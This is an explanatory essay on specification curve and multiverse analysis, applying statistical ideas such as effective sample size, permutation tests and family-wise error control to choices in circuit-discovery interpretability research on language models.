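They also re-evaluated the circuit for indirect object identification. Its *faithfulness*, meaning how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour, was originally 87% of the logit difference. Ablating connections instead of heads pushed the median well above 100%, and resample ablation generally gave lower scores than mean ablation. Larger reference sets also gave higher faithfulness. This makes sense because mean ablation with a single reference sentence is the same as resample ablation, and a small reference set gives something between resample ablation and mean ablation over a large set.

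Faithfulness has several definitions. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.25/2.5 = 90%, while averaging the per-sentence percentages, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) first subtracts the fully ablated model's score from both the circuit's and the full model's. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the fully ablated model 2, faithfulness is 75% without this subtraction and (3 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 50% with it.

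Later work has found the same sensitivity in newer models, though not everywhere. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) looked for circuits that complete the documentation of Python functions, using activations from corrupted prompts as replacements. With mean activations instead, circuits in two models had an accuracy of 0.00, but a circuit in a third model still reached 0.92. The circuits that stayed accurate under other replacements generally kept most of the network. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), by contrast, all the methods agreed. The model had learned from examples to give sums that were one too high, and ablating certain heads returned it to ordinary addition whether the replacement was zero, a mean or an activation chosen for each input. Agreement like this is good evidence, because the conclusion holds for three effects that could have differed.

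One solution is to choose the ablation that fits a precise question. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ask how well the model could do without a component's information, so they replace the component's output with the constant that hurts performance least. Other replacements can feed misleading values to later layers, and the extra damage makes the component look more important than it is. But someone who wants to know what happens when a head carries the wrong name still needs resample ablation.

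### The corrupted sentence matters too

Patching can detect only what differs between the clean and corrupted sentences. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives an example from a programming task in which both prompts of a pair use the same variable name. Patching misses the part of the circuit that copies this name, because the copied value is the same in both runs. In the running example, if the two sentences differ only in the second "John", patching can't detect a component that carries only the other two names.

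An instruction such as "change the name" doesn't fully specify the experiment either. *Compared to What?* (2026) discusses the same problem with prompts that change an attribute such as a patient's gender. A researcher can write the changed prompt in many ways, and the model may respond to them differently, so "the effect of gender" has no unique value until the researcher specifies which versions count.

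Specifications can disagree even when they share an estimand. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions and checked every possible circuit. Under a single criterion, many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly.

### Which options belong on one curve?

Options can share a specification curve if they would give the same answer with unlimited data. If they would give different answers, the analyst has to work out whether one option measures the same quantity poorly or measures a different one.

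| How the options differ | What to do | Example for head 9.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Same quantity, similar accuracy | Pool them | Seeds for sampling sentences from the same templates |
| Same quantity, one option noisier or biased | Keep the better option | 50 or 5,000 sentences; a fast approximation to patching or the exact calculation |
| Different quantities | Draw separate curves | Zero, mean or resample ablation; which words to corrupt; which metric |
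| Unknown | Draw separate curves and call them exploratory | A new set of sentence templates |

The analyst should do this sorting before seeing the results, which would otherwise make it too easy to pool only the specifications that agree. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) follows the third row. It measures how the effects of fixed sets of heads change between removal and the two directions of patching, without assuming that one circuit is correct for all three interventions.

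Some options are nearly, but not exactly, equivalent. In *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, Prallon (2026) proposes a "robustness radius" for regressions, which measures how far the estimands of the alternative analyses are from the main analysis's estimand. It accounts for sampling error and the correlation between regressions, so an analyst could use it to decide how much difference to tolerate.

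By this rule, Zhang and Nanda's grid has to be split by more than metric, because the corrupted words and the method of corruption also change the estimand. The split gives twelve curves with one point each, and adding points would require repeating each specification with new samples of sentences. Del Giudice and Gangestad prefer six comparable specifications to a thousand that aren't comparable, so having few points may not be a reason to avoid the split.

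## Why are a thousand specifications not a thousand observations?

Even when specifications share an estimand, their estimates are not separate pieces of evidence. Suppose 1,000 specifications for one attention head, all run on the same 500 sentences, give an average effect of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.20/√1,000 ≈ 0.006, which puts the average about 16 standard errors above zero. This overstates the evidence that the head matters, because averaging can't remove an error that all the estimates share.

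### The effective number of specifications

Imagine drawing a fresh set of 500 sentences many times and rerunning all S specifications on each set. Suppose every estimate varies between sets with variance σ², and any two estimates have correlation r. The variance of their sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. There are S variances, each equal to σ², and S(S − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ². Dividing by S² gives the variance of the average:

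Var(average) = [Sσ² + S(S − 1)rσ²] / S² = (σ²/S) × [1 + (S − 1)r]

The average of n independent estimates would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the *effective number* of specifications:

n_eff = S / [1 + (S − 1)r]

With S = 1,000 and r = 0.5, this is 1,000/500.5, or about 2, so the average of the thousand estimates is only about as precise as the average of two independent ones.

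| Correlation r | S = 10 | S = 1,000 | S = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.17 | 90.99 | 99.99 |
| 0.2 | 3.57 | 4.98 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The effective number never exceeds 1/r, however many specifications the analyst adds. If the correlations differ from pair to pair, the formula still holds with r as their average.

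A t-test across specifications also underestimates σ², because it estimates σ² from the spread of the curve. An error that all the estimates share moves the whole curve up or down without spreading it out, so the expected variance within the curve is only (1 − r)σ². With S = 1,000 and r = 0.5, the estimated variance of the average is about 0.0005σ², when the true variance is about 0.5σ². The standard error is therefore too small by a factor of about 32. If a head has no effect under any specification and the errors are normally distributed, a test designed to have a 5% false positive rate would have a rate of about 95%.

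A tight curve is also weak evidence of precision, because a high correlation r makes the curve tighter. An analyst can't estimate r from a single curve, and has to resample the sentences and recompute every specification. This takes little compute if the effects on individual sentences were saved.

Lefort-Besnard, Nichols and Maumet (2025), in *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, simulated brain-scan results from 20 to 100 analysis pipelines, with no true effect and correlations of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 between pipelines. A standard method of combining the results, which assumes independence, had a "dramatically inflated" false-positive rate, while methods that accounted for the correlations stayed close to 5%. In one simulation, 17 of the 20 pipelines had a correlation of 0.8 with one another and the other three were independent. The formula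 gives an effective number of 1.7 for this case, compared with 1.2 if all 20 are correlated at 0.8, so three independent pipelines add little to an equally weighted average.

### More specifications, same data

Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies*, propose a way to average the results without counting the data more than once. They assume the worst case, in which all K analyses share their sampling error completely. If each analysis has standard error se, and the true effects differ between analyses with standard deviation τ, the standard error of the average should be

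√(se² + τ²/K)

Adding more analyses shrinks only the second term. Ordinary meta-analysis combines studies with separate participants, so it divides both terms by K. If it were applied to identical copies of one analysis, the estimated uncertainty would approach zero as the number of copies grew.

Bartoš and colleagues applied both formulas to 1,667 of the specifications that Orben and Przybylski had run on teenagers' technology use. Both gave an average association of −0.01, but the 95% interval was −0.011 to −0.009 with ordinary meta-analysis and −0.03 to 0.01 with the corrected version. They also computed Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The Bayes factor was 2.3 × 10⁷⁸ in favour of an association with the ordinary method, and about 50 in favour of no association with the corrected one.

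The same holds for measurements of an attention head. If 500 sentences give a standard error of 0.02, analyzing them under a thousand specifications leaves it at about 0.02. Halving it takes 2,000 sentences. Neither more specifications nor more sentences would show whether the head has the same function in another GPT-2 small model trained from a different random initialization.

### Could specifications be a random sample?

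The τ²/K term also depends on the assumption that the analyses represent the whole population of plausible ones. Otherwise, the differences between them don't average out. Bartoš and colleagues think this assumption is easier to defend when many independent teams analyse the same data than when one team builds a multiverse.

A theorem by Bruno de Finetti helps explain what the assumption involves. It shows that anyone who regards a potentially endless series of results as exchangeable must treat them as independent draws from a single unknown distribution. The standard example is a coin of unknown bias, where each toss gives information about the bias and so about later tosses. If specifications were like coin tosses, the ones in the grid would give information about those that nobody has run, and the curve would estimate a distribution over all plausible analyses.

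The theorem holds only approximately for finite series. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) shows that if k results are taken from n exchangeable ones, each with c possible values, the independent-draws description gives their probabilities to within 2ck/n. For ten yes-or-no verdicts from a pool of 1,000, this bound is 0.04. If the ten verdicts are the entire pool, the bound is 4, which is uninformative because probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

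Poirier (2010) emphasises in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* that exchangeability in de Finetti's sense is a property of someone's beliefs. An analyst's beliefs about a grid built by crossing several choices aren't exchangeable, even if she has no idea which options give higher estimates. Exchangeability would require her to consider every pair of results equally correlated, but she knows that two specifications differing only in their sampling seed will probably give closer results than two that differ in metric, threshold and ablation.

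She could treat options as draws from a population only if she defined that population, for example as all the ablation methods a competent researcher might use, and then picked from it at random. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random subset when a grid is too large to run in full. That subset supports conclusions about the rest of the grid but not about options outside the grid. They concede that nobody can think of every valid analysis in one sitting, and that different experts will list different analyses.

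Mahale's grid of circuit-discovery specifications departs from random sampling in several ways:

- **People chose the options.** Every option came from a published implementation, but optimal ablation is missing because the software library that Mahale used doesn't include it.
- **Some options exist only under others.** Because the kind of corruption matters only to some ablation methods, each of those has four times as many specifications as a method that doesn't use a corrupted sentence.
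- **Some specifications fail.** A seventh objective for the discovery algorithm crashed every time. Of the 15,840 specifications that remained, 8,279 found no circuit that passed the threshold. The failure rate was 0.3% with one metric and 78% with another. As a result, a metric meant to supply a quarter of the results supplied 52% of them.

### Exchangeability within families

A weaker assumption, *partial exchangeability*, is often more plausible. The analyst sorts the specifications into families and assumes only that swapping labels within a family makes no difference. In interpretability, sentence templates are a good candidate for this assumption, because a researcher can write hundreds and pick some at random. Templates about shops might form one family and templates about offices another.

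A hierarchical model can use this structure:

estimate_fs = μ + a_f + b_fs + error_fs

Here μ is the overall average, a_f is how far family f lies from it, and b_fs is how far template s lies from the average of its family. Two shop templates share the same a_f, so under the model they tend to be more alike than a shop template and an office template.

The errors can be correlated too, for instance if all the templates use the same list of names. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) distinguishes these two sources of dependence. Estimation errors are correlated when estimates come from the same individuals, and true effects are correlated when groups of studies share a laboratory or a country. A model that omits either source can produce too many false positives.

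A hierarchical model that treats the a_f as draws from one distribution assumes that the families are exchangeable. Three families also give little information about how much families vary. The analyst can instead estimate each family's average separately, but then she has no basis for a claim about families she didn't test. Rohrer and colleagues write that the multiverse idea "points ultimately toward some sort of multilevel model", meaning a hierarchical one, but the analyst still has to decide what the levels are.

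### Near-duplicates

Suppose five specifications give estimates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their median and mean are both 0.5. Adding four more copies of the last specification raises the median to 0.9 and the mean to 0.68, although the copies contain no new information about the head.

A grid can easily fill up with options that hardly differ. Simonsohn and colleagues give the example of transforming a variable with log(x + 1) or log(x + 1.1). Linde and colleagues imagine a dataset with a billion observations and a million specifications, each leaving out one observation close to the mean. The results would agree almost perfectly and look very robust, but the analyst would not have varied anything important. In Mahale's grid, the 7,561 specifications that produced a circuit yielded only 3,218 distinct circuits.

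*Pruning* removes redundant specifications before the analysis. Linde and colleagues suggest that independent experts review the list and reject options. Most people would drop log(x + 1.1), but it is less obvious whether a square root is different enough from a logarithm to keep. Pruning must also be based on how similar the methods are, not how similar their results are. Agreement between two quite different methods is evidence of robustness, and removing one of them because they agree would discard that evidence.

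*Clustering* groups specifications with similar results and counts each group once. This is a problem because, as Saraceno and Calcagnì point out, specifications with nearly the same options can give very different results, and specifications with very different options can give similar ones. The analyst also has to choose a distance measure and the number of clusters.

One can also keep every specification and give highly correlated ones less weight. The standard method, generalised least squares, chooses the weights that make the average most precise. If two estimates have a correlation of 0.99 and a third is independent of both, the weights are about a quarter, a quarter and a half, so the two near-duplicates together count about as much as the third estimate. Lefort-Besnard and colleagues tried this on real brain scans. For 24 similar pipelines from a single laboratory, it gave almost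 the same result as equal weights. But for 55 brain maps from different teams, methods based on equal weights found a significant effect in 9% to 14% of the brain volume, while two versions of generalised least squares found one in 48% and 60%. Most of the extra area came from a subgroup of teams whose results were opposite to the majority's. Generalised least squares computes its weights by inverting the correlation matrix, and small changes in a complicated matrix can greatly change its inverse. Lefort-Besnard and colleagues recommend equal weights by default, with a correction for correlation in the standard error.

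*Weighting by family* is simpler. When a team submits several estimates, Bartoš and colleagues suggest dividing the team's weight among them. In the example above, treating the five copies of 0.9 as one family brings both the mean and the median back to 0.5. But if the specification that gave 0.8 uses nearly the same method as the copies, the analyst might put it in their family too. That leaves four families instead of five and lowers the weighted mean to 0.42 and the weighted median to 0.35. An analyst using Bayesian model averaging faces the same decision when setting prior weights for similar models.

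Weighting by family is the easiest of these remedies for a reader to check, provided that the analyst defines the families before seeing any results. Reporting the unweighted summary as well is useful, because a large gap between the two summaries means the conclusion depends on how the analyst counts specifications.

### Bootstrapping a grid that is already complete

An ordinary bootstrap redraws the units, such as sentences, to estimate how much a result would vary in a new sample. Mahale's interval for the flip rate comes from redrawing the specifications of a grid that has already run in full, so it can't measure that variation. The interval is less than two percentage points wide, but it holds only "given the grid".

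The procedure may still be useful for testing how sensitive a summary is to the grid's composition, since each redraw leaves some specifications out and counts others two or three times. A summary that changes a lot across redraws depends on a few specifications. For the estimates 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the median stays at 0.5 in only 37% of redraws, so relying on it would be unwise.

Near-duplicates distort this test too. With the four extra copies of 0.9, the median stays at 0.9 in 63% of redraws. The copies moved the median to a worse value and made it look more stable.

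Resampling individual specifications also misrepresents how grids differ between researchers. Another researcher's grid would usually lack a whole option, such as an ablation method, along with every specification that uses it, rather than one specification out of thousands. The analyst can imitate this by leaving out one option at a time and recalculating the summary.

Redrawing options with replacement is less reliable, because most choices have only a few options. Two draws from n items pick the same item with probability 1/n, and an item always agrees with itself, so the average flip rate across redraws is F × (1 − 1/n) rather than F. That is 50% too low for two items and 20% too low for five, though the error is negligible for thousands. Mahale had this problem with groups of two to five specifications and reported their flip rates without usable intervals. Leaving out one option at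 a time avoids the problem because it never compares an item with a copy of itself.

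## How does a permutation test judge the whole curve at once?

Because specifications share their data, the spread within a curve doesn't show how far the whole curve could have moved by chance. Calculating this with a formula would require the correlation between every pair of specifications. Simonsohn and colleagues instead simulate datasets in which the effect is known to be absent, run every specification on each one, and check whether the real curve is unusual compared with the simulated curves.

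### Shuffling the names of hurricanes

The hurricane data cover 94 storms. For each storm there is a name, several measures of its strength, the damage it did and the number of people it killed. The test has five steps:

1. Run all 1,728 specifications on the real data and compute one number that summarises the curve, such as the number of statistically significant estimates. For the hurricanes this is 37.
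2. Shuffle the column of names, so that the storm that was Katrina might now be Andrew. Leave every other column alone.
3. Run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data and compute the same summary number.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Simonsohn and colleagues did this 500 times.
5. Count how many shuffled datasets gave a number at least as extreme as the real one. Their share is the p-value.

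In the shuffled datasets, any link between names and deaths is due to chance. Yet 425 of the 500 had 37 or more significant estimates, so p = 425/500 = 0.85. By this measure, the real names predict deaths no better than random ones.

### Why every specification gets the same shuffle

Suppose names have no effect. Then each storm would have killed the same number of people under any other name, and the real assignment of names is one of many that could have come up. Call the summary number T. The real T and the 500 shuffled ones are exchangeable, so if we sort all 501, the real one is equally likely to be in any position (ignoring ties). The probability that it is among the top 25 is 25/501, or just under 5%.

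This argument holds however T is calculated. T could come from one regression or from 1,728, and those regressions can differ and be correlated in any way, because every shuffled dataset goes through the same regressions and reproduces the same pattern of correlations. The argument still requires the storms to be exchangeable.

The test must apply each shuffle to every specification. For example, two specifications might be so similar that they always agree, each with a false-positive rate of 5%. With a common shuffle, both are significant in 5% of the shuffled datasets, which is the correct rate. With separate shuffles, an analyst would find both significant only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, and would conclude that a pair of significant results is twenty times rarer than it is. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) applies the same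 principle to mixed-effects models, which are regressions for grouped data such as repeated measurements of the same people. Its test randomly flips signs instead of shuffling labels, and uses the same flips for every specification.

When specifications are dependent, a large number of significant results can be unremarkable. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Run All the Models! Dealing With Data Analytic Flexibility*, Julia Rohrer describes a study of whether firstborns differ in personality from their younger siblings. For one trait, the tendency to return favours, she and her colleagues ran at least 720 specifications, and about 10% were significant. If these had been 720 independent tests of a true null hypothesis, we would expect about 36 significant results, give or take 6, and 72 would be very strong evidence of an effect. But when they shuffled birth order, 77 of 500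 datasets had at least as high a share of significant results (p = 0.154). Similar specifications tend to become significant together, so some shuffled datasets have hardly any significant results and others have many.

### Specifications with faulty p-values

The joint test can also work when the individual specifications give wrong p-values. Simonsohn and colleagues show this with simulated data in the supplement to their 2020 article. The outcome is a count, and five measured variables each have a correlation of 0.85 with a hidden variable that has no effect on the outcome. The analyst runs a separate Poisson regression for each measured variable. Poisson regression is a standard method for counts, but it makes a strict assumption about how much they vary, which the simulated counts violate.

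Each regression on its own rejects the true null hypothesis more than 40% of the time, when it should do so only 5% of the time. The joint test of all five has a false-positive rate of 5% or slightly more, whichever of three summary numbers the analyst uses. Its rate stays near 5% because the regressions produce as many spurious results in the resampled datasets as in the original one, so a large number of them is not unusual.

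Resampling each regression separately would also have lowered its false-positive rate to 5%, but the joint test has more power. When Simonsohn and colleagues gave the hidden variable a real effect, the joint test detected it more often than the single regressions did. A likely reason is that five noisy measurements of the hidden variable contain more information than one.

### Could any storm have received any name?

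The test requires exchangeable storms, but it isn't quite true that any storm could have received any name. Between 1953 and 1978, forecasters gave Atlantic storms only women's names. (The supplement mentions the change in 1979 but has the genders the wrong way round. Audrey struck in 1957.)

If storms before 1979 were deadlier for some other reason, such as poorer forecasts, feminine names would go with more deaths even if nobody paid attention to names. Shuffling names across all years destroys this pattern, so the real data could differ from the shuffled data even if names had no effect. Only some of the 1,728 specifications adjust for the year. A safer test would shuffle names only among storms from the same period. The test found no significant effect, so this problem didn't produce a false positive.

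Exchangeability is easier to defend when researchers assign the labels themselves, as Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did in a hiring experiment, the second example in the 2015 paper. They applied for real jobs with fictitious résumés, randomly giving each one either a distinctively Black name, such as Jamal or Lakisha, or a name such as Greg or Emily. The shuffle should still ideally follow the experiment's design. Most employers received four résumés with names that varied in implied race, so the cleanest shuffle would swap names only among résumés sent to the same employer.

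An attention head has no randomly assigned name, so an interpretability researcher has to find something else to shuffle.

### Which number should summarise the curve?

In 2015, Simonsohn and colleagues summarized the curve with three numbers: the median estimate, the share of estimates with the *dominant sign* (the sign most estimates have), and the share of estimates that have the dominant sign and are significant.

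Estimates from the same data tend to share a sign, so most will be positive in one shuffled dataset and negative in another. The test uses the share of estimates with the dominant sign, whichever sign that is, so it is two-sided and treats 80% positive and 80% negative as equally extreme.

For the hiring experiment, Simonsohn and colleagues tested two claims with the same 90 specifications. They used three samples (men, women or both), fifteen measures of résumé quality and two kinds of regression. The 2015 paper gives these results:

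| Claim | Median effect | Estimates with the predicted sign | Predicted sign and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storms with feminine names kill more people | 1.63 deaths (p = 0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.850) |
| Applicants with Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 percentage points (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |
| Applicants with Black names gain less from a better résumé | 2.0 percentage points (p = 0.030) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.13) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.162) |

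Hall and colleagues called the first row's figure of 1.63 deaths the mean. The 2020 supplement keeps the same grids of 1,728 and 90 specifications.

Agreement on the sign is weak evidence. Almost 99% of the hurricane estimates are positive, but about 16% of the shuffled datasets are just as lopsided. For callbacks, all 90 estimates have the predicted sign, but the p-value is 0.125. The table counts a tie as half, and no dataset can exceed 90 out of 90, so this p-value means about a quarter of the shuffled datasets also had 90 estimates with the same sign. The 90 specifications are probably close to duplicates for this claim, because they differ mainly in which of fifteen measures of résumé quality they use, and that choice matters more for the claim about better résumés.

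The other two summary numbers give strong evidence of an effect on callbacks. None of the 500 shuffles matched the real data on either number, so p < 0.002 for each.

The claim about better résumés is harder to judge. Only the median gives a p-value below 0.05, and an analyst who tries three summary numbers and reports the best one has three chances of a false positive. The simplest correction divides the threshold by three, to about 0.017, and the median's p-value of 0.030 is above that. The p-value also has some random error, because 500 shuffles can only estimate it to within about 0.015 either way. Bertrand and Mullainathan had reported that better résumés significantly helped applicants with White-sounding names but not those with Black names. They didn't test whether the two effects differed, and according to the supplement, the difference isn't significant in either specification in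 their article.

An analyst should therefore choose the summary number before seeing the results. The 2020 version of the method replaces the share of estimates with the dominant sign by *Stouffer's Z*. To calculate it, convert the p-value from each of the K specifications into a z-score, add up the z-scores and divide by √K:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K) / √K

If the specifications were independent and the null hypothesis true, Z would follow a standard normal distribution, and values beyond ±1.96 would occur 5% of the time. Correlation between specifications makes Z vary much more, so the analyst has to estimate its distribution by resampling.

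*Inference with specification curve analysis*, part of the documentation for specr, an R package that draws specification curves, shuffles the outcome in an example dataset to remove any real effect and then runs 24 regressions. Stouffer's Z was −5.32. Under a standard normal distribution, a value that far from zero has a probability of about one in ten million. But 95% of the resampled values lay between −7.02 and 6.81, and the correct p-value was 0.128. A range that wide implies an average correlation of about 0.5 between the specifications, according to the variance formula for correlated estimates.

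### When nobody randomised anything

Shuffling can remove too much when the data do not come from an experiment, as most data in social science do not. For example, birth order may be related to age. Shuffling birth order breaks its link with personality, as intended, but also its link with age. For a specification that controls for age, the test then compares the real data with datasets that differ in more than the absence of an effect.

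For such data, Simonsohn and colleagues use a *bootstrap under the null*. The analyst changes the outcome so that the estimated effect is exactly zero, and then resamples. As specr implements it, the procedure goes like this:

1. In each specification k, take the estimated effect b_k and subtract its contribution from every person's outcome: y*_k = y_k − b_k x_k. If the estimate is 0.4, someone with x = 2 and y = 3 gets a new outcome of 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2.
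2. Draw as many rows as the dataset contains, at random and with replacement. Use the same rows for every specification.
3. Run each specification on those rows, with its own modified outcome and its usual control variables.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say 1,000 times, and compare the real curve with the resulting curves.

Using the same resampled rows for every specification preserves the dependence between their estimates, just as using the same shuffle does. In specr's main example, the median estimate across 24 specifications is 0.44, while 95% of the medians under the null lie between −0.06 and 0.06. None of the 1,000 resampled curves is as extreme as the real one, so the p-value is (0 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.001. Adding 1 to both counts includes the real dataset among the possibilities, since we can't conclude from 1,000 draws that a p-value is zero.

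The bootstrap doesn't have the exact guarantee that shuffling gives in a randomised experiment. It treats the rows as a random sample from a population, and it works best with many rows. If the rows come in groups, such as pupils in classrooms, the analyst should generally draw whole groups. Subtracting b_k x_k makes sense only in models that are linear in the outcome, so specr doesn't run the test on logistic regressions.

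Coding mistakes can also be hard to spot. An earlier function for this test, boot_null() in development versions of specr, refitted each specification on too many rows. This made the null curves too narrow and the p-values too small, and specr's developers now ask anyone who used the function to recompute their results.

### What a rejection means

A rejection supports only the claim that the effect is not zero in at least one specification, as *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* also points out. For callbacks, the p-value in "85 of 90, p < 0.002" applies to the whole set, so it doesn't confirm any individual significant result.

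A small p-value doesn't show that the specifications agree on the size of the effect. In specr's main example, half of the 24 specifications use one explanatory variable and have a median estimate of 0.61, while the other half use a different one and have a median of 0.26. Yet the p-value is about 0.001 for each half and for all 24 together.

Whether a rejection is evidence of causation depends on how the data were generated. In the hiring experiment, researchers assigned names to résumés at random, so the rejection is good evidence that the names affected callbacks, though it doesn't show which aspect of a name mattered. Simonsohn and colleagues raise this problem for the hurricanes, comparing "Adolf" with "Angel" to show that a feminine name may also sound gentler or less evil than a masculine one.

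With observational data, a rejection shows only that at least one specification still finds an association after applying its controls. That association may come from a confounder it didn't control for. In a simulated example by Semken and Rossell, the joint test rejects every time although the true effect is zero.

A large p-value also does not show that there is no effect. There were only 94 hurricanes, and one of them, Katrina, caused 1,833 deaths, so a modest effect of names would be hard to detect. A test that uses the median as its summary number may also miss a real effect when unsuitable specifications outnumber sound ones, as they did in Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulated grid.

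### Doubts about the test

Richard Artner examined the method in his 2022 doctoral thesis at the University of Leuven. According to the summary published by IOPS, a graduate school for psychometrics, his simulations showed that it often produces invalid p-values, and simpler alternatives did better in every scenario he studied. Shuffling is guaranteed to keep the false-positive rate at 5% only when the units are exchangeable, and the bootstrap has no such guarantee. The failures therefore probably come from the bootstrap or from shuffling data whose units were not exchangeable.

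The specr package raises a different concern, that any inference test is "futile" on a curve that includes options wrongly treated as arbitrary. It cites Del Giudice and Gangestad's warning about such options. The package left out joint inference for a long time, and added it only because users kept asking.

Simonsohn and colleagues would reply that such options should not have been in the set. In their 2020 article, they recommend varying as many ad hoc assumptions as possible "without testing any specifications that are not theoretically grounded". This is a fair defence of the method as designed, but it assumes that the analyst can recognise the valid specifications.

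Researchers who disagree about which specifications are valid can each run the test on their own list. If they reach the same conclusion, they don't need to settle which list is better. The hurricane debate was partly a disagreement of this kind. *PNAS*, which published the original study, also printed four letters in which critics argued about, among other things, whether to include the deadliest storms and whether to adjust for the damage a storm caused. Simonsohn and colleagues kept the original team's position on both questions and changed only arbitrary details. Almost any such change made the effect non-significant, so the claim was fragile even under the original team's own assumptions.

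## Which individual specifications survive correction for running them all?

After a joint test rejects, a researcher will often want to report one specification in particular, but the joint test doesn't limit how often claims about individual specifications are false. Suppose one specification out of twenty has a real effect and a tiny p-value, while the other nineteen have no effect. The joint test correctly rejects, but if the researcher then reports one of the nineteen because it happened to reach p = 0.03, her claim is false.

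The problem disappears if all the specifications share an estimand and none is biased. Their null hypotheses are then either all true or all false, so rejecting the joint null means rejecting every one of them. But in most grids, the estimands or the biases differ. The null hypothesis for a single specification s is that μ_s + bias_s = 0, meaning its estimate would approach zero with unlimited data. That hypothesis can be true for some specifications and false for others.

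Counting small p-values is no safer. In *PIMA*, a talk on one of the methods below, Finos (2024) showed a multiverse analysis of data generated without any effects, in which 43% of the tested coefficients had p-values of 0.05 or less. The joint p-value was about 0.09, and no coefficient stayed significant after correction.

### Two error rates

Let R be the number of specifications an analyst declares significant, and V the number of those that have no effect. The two usual error rates are

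family-wise error rate = P(V ≥ 1)

false discovery rate = E[V / max(R, 1)]

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of making any false claim. With twelve independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, it is 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025) uses clinical trials as an example of why to control it, since one false positive can lead doctors to adopt an ineffective therapy. Control is *weak* if it holds only when every null hypothesis is true, and *strong* if it holds no matter which are true. The joint test gives weak control, but choosing a specification afterwards requires strong control.

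The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false claims among all claims made. Controlling it at 5% allows an average of five false claims in a list of 100, which makes real effects easier to detect. But the guarantee applies to the whole list, so any one entry a researcher picks out could be false. The problem is worse when specifications share data. If 100 specifications are near-duplicates with no effect, then none is significant in about 95% of samples, and nearly all are significant in the other 5%. The false discovery rate is still 5%, even though every claim made in those 5% of samples is false.

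The simplest way to get strong family-wise control is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. It works under any dependence between the tests, but for the 1,728 hurricane specifications it would require a p-value below 0.00003, which is far too strict when many of the specifications are nearly the same.

### Flipping signs

Girardi, Vesely and colleagues (2024), in *Post-selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)*, use resampling to make the correction only as strict as the specifications require. Their method starts from each observation's contribution to the evidence for an effect. In a linear regression of y on x with control variables, the contribution of observation i is

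ν_i = (x_i − x̂_i)(y_i − ŷ_i) / σ²

where x̂_i and ŷ_i are the values that the controls alone would predict, and σ² is the error variance. If someone's x and y are both higher than predicted, or both lower, the contribution is positive. The sum of the contributions, divided by √n, is the *score*, and a score far from zero is evidence of an effect.

If x has no effect, each contribution has a mean of zero, so reversing its sign changes neither its mean nor its variance. The analyst can simulate data with no effect by flipping these signs at random. Shuffling the residuals would work only if they all had the same variance. The analyst uses the same flip for an observation in every specification, which preserves the dependence between specifications, as a shared shuffle does.

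Here is a made-up example with four observations and two specifications, leaving out the constants:

| Observation | Specification 1 | Specification 2 | One random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | keep |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | flip |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | flip |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | keep |
| Sum before flipping | 9 | 8 | |
| Sum after flipping | 5 | 0 | |

The next step is to divide each sum by its standard deviation under random flipping, which is 7.55 for specification 1 and 6 for specification 2. The observed scores become 1.19 and 1.33. (With control variables, this standard deviation depends slightly on which signs were flipped, and PIMA adjusts for that to improve accuracy in small samples.)

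The *maxT* method of Westfall and Young then compares each observed score with the largest score from any specification under each sign pattern, using absolute values. Four observations have 16 possible sign patterns. Specification 2's own score is at least 1.33 in 6 of them, so its ordinary p-value is 6/16 = 0.375. The larger of the two specifications' scores is at least 1.33 in 8 of them, so the adjusted p-value is 8/16 = 0.5. Bonferroni would give 0.75. With more observations, the analyst draws a random sample of the patterns.

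The size of the correction depends on how similar the specifications are. If 81 specifications are identical, the largest score equals any single score, and the 5% cut-off stays at about 1.96. If they are independent, the cut-off rises to about 3.4. For normally distributed scores, any other pattern of correlation gives a cut-off between these two. Adding near-duplicates therefore barely raises the cut-off, but every quite different specification an analyst adds makes it harder for the others to survive correction.

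An analyst can choose a specification after seeing all the adjusted p-values, because the probability of any false positive in the set is at most about 5%. Finos ended his talk with "Enjoy p-hacking, it is now valid!", but he also required researchers to plan every specification in advance and make sure each is a valid model.

### How many specifications have an effect?

The theory behind maxT is *closed testing*. The analyst runs a joint test on every subset of the specifications and declares an effect in specification A only if the test rejects every subset that contains A. This gives strong control because any false claim requires the test to reject the subset of all specifications that truly have no effect, which happens at most 5% of the time.

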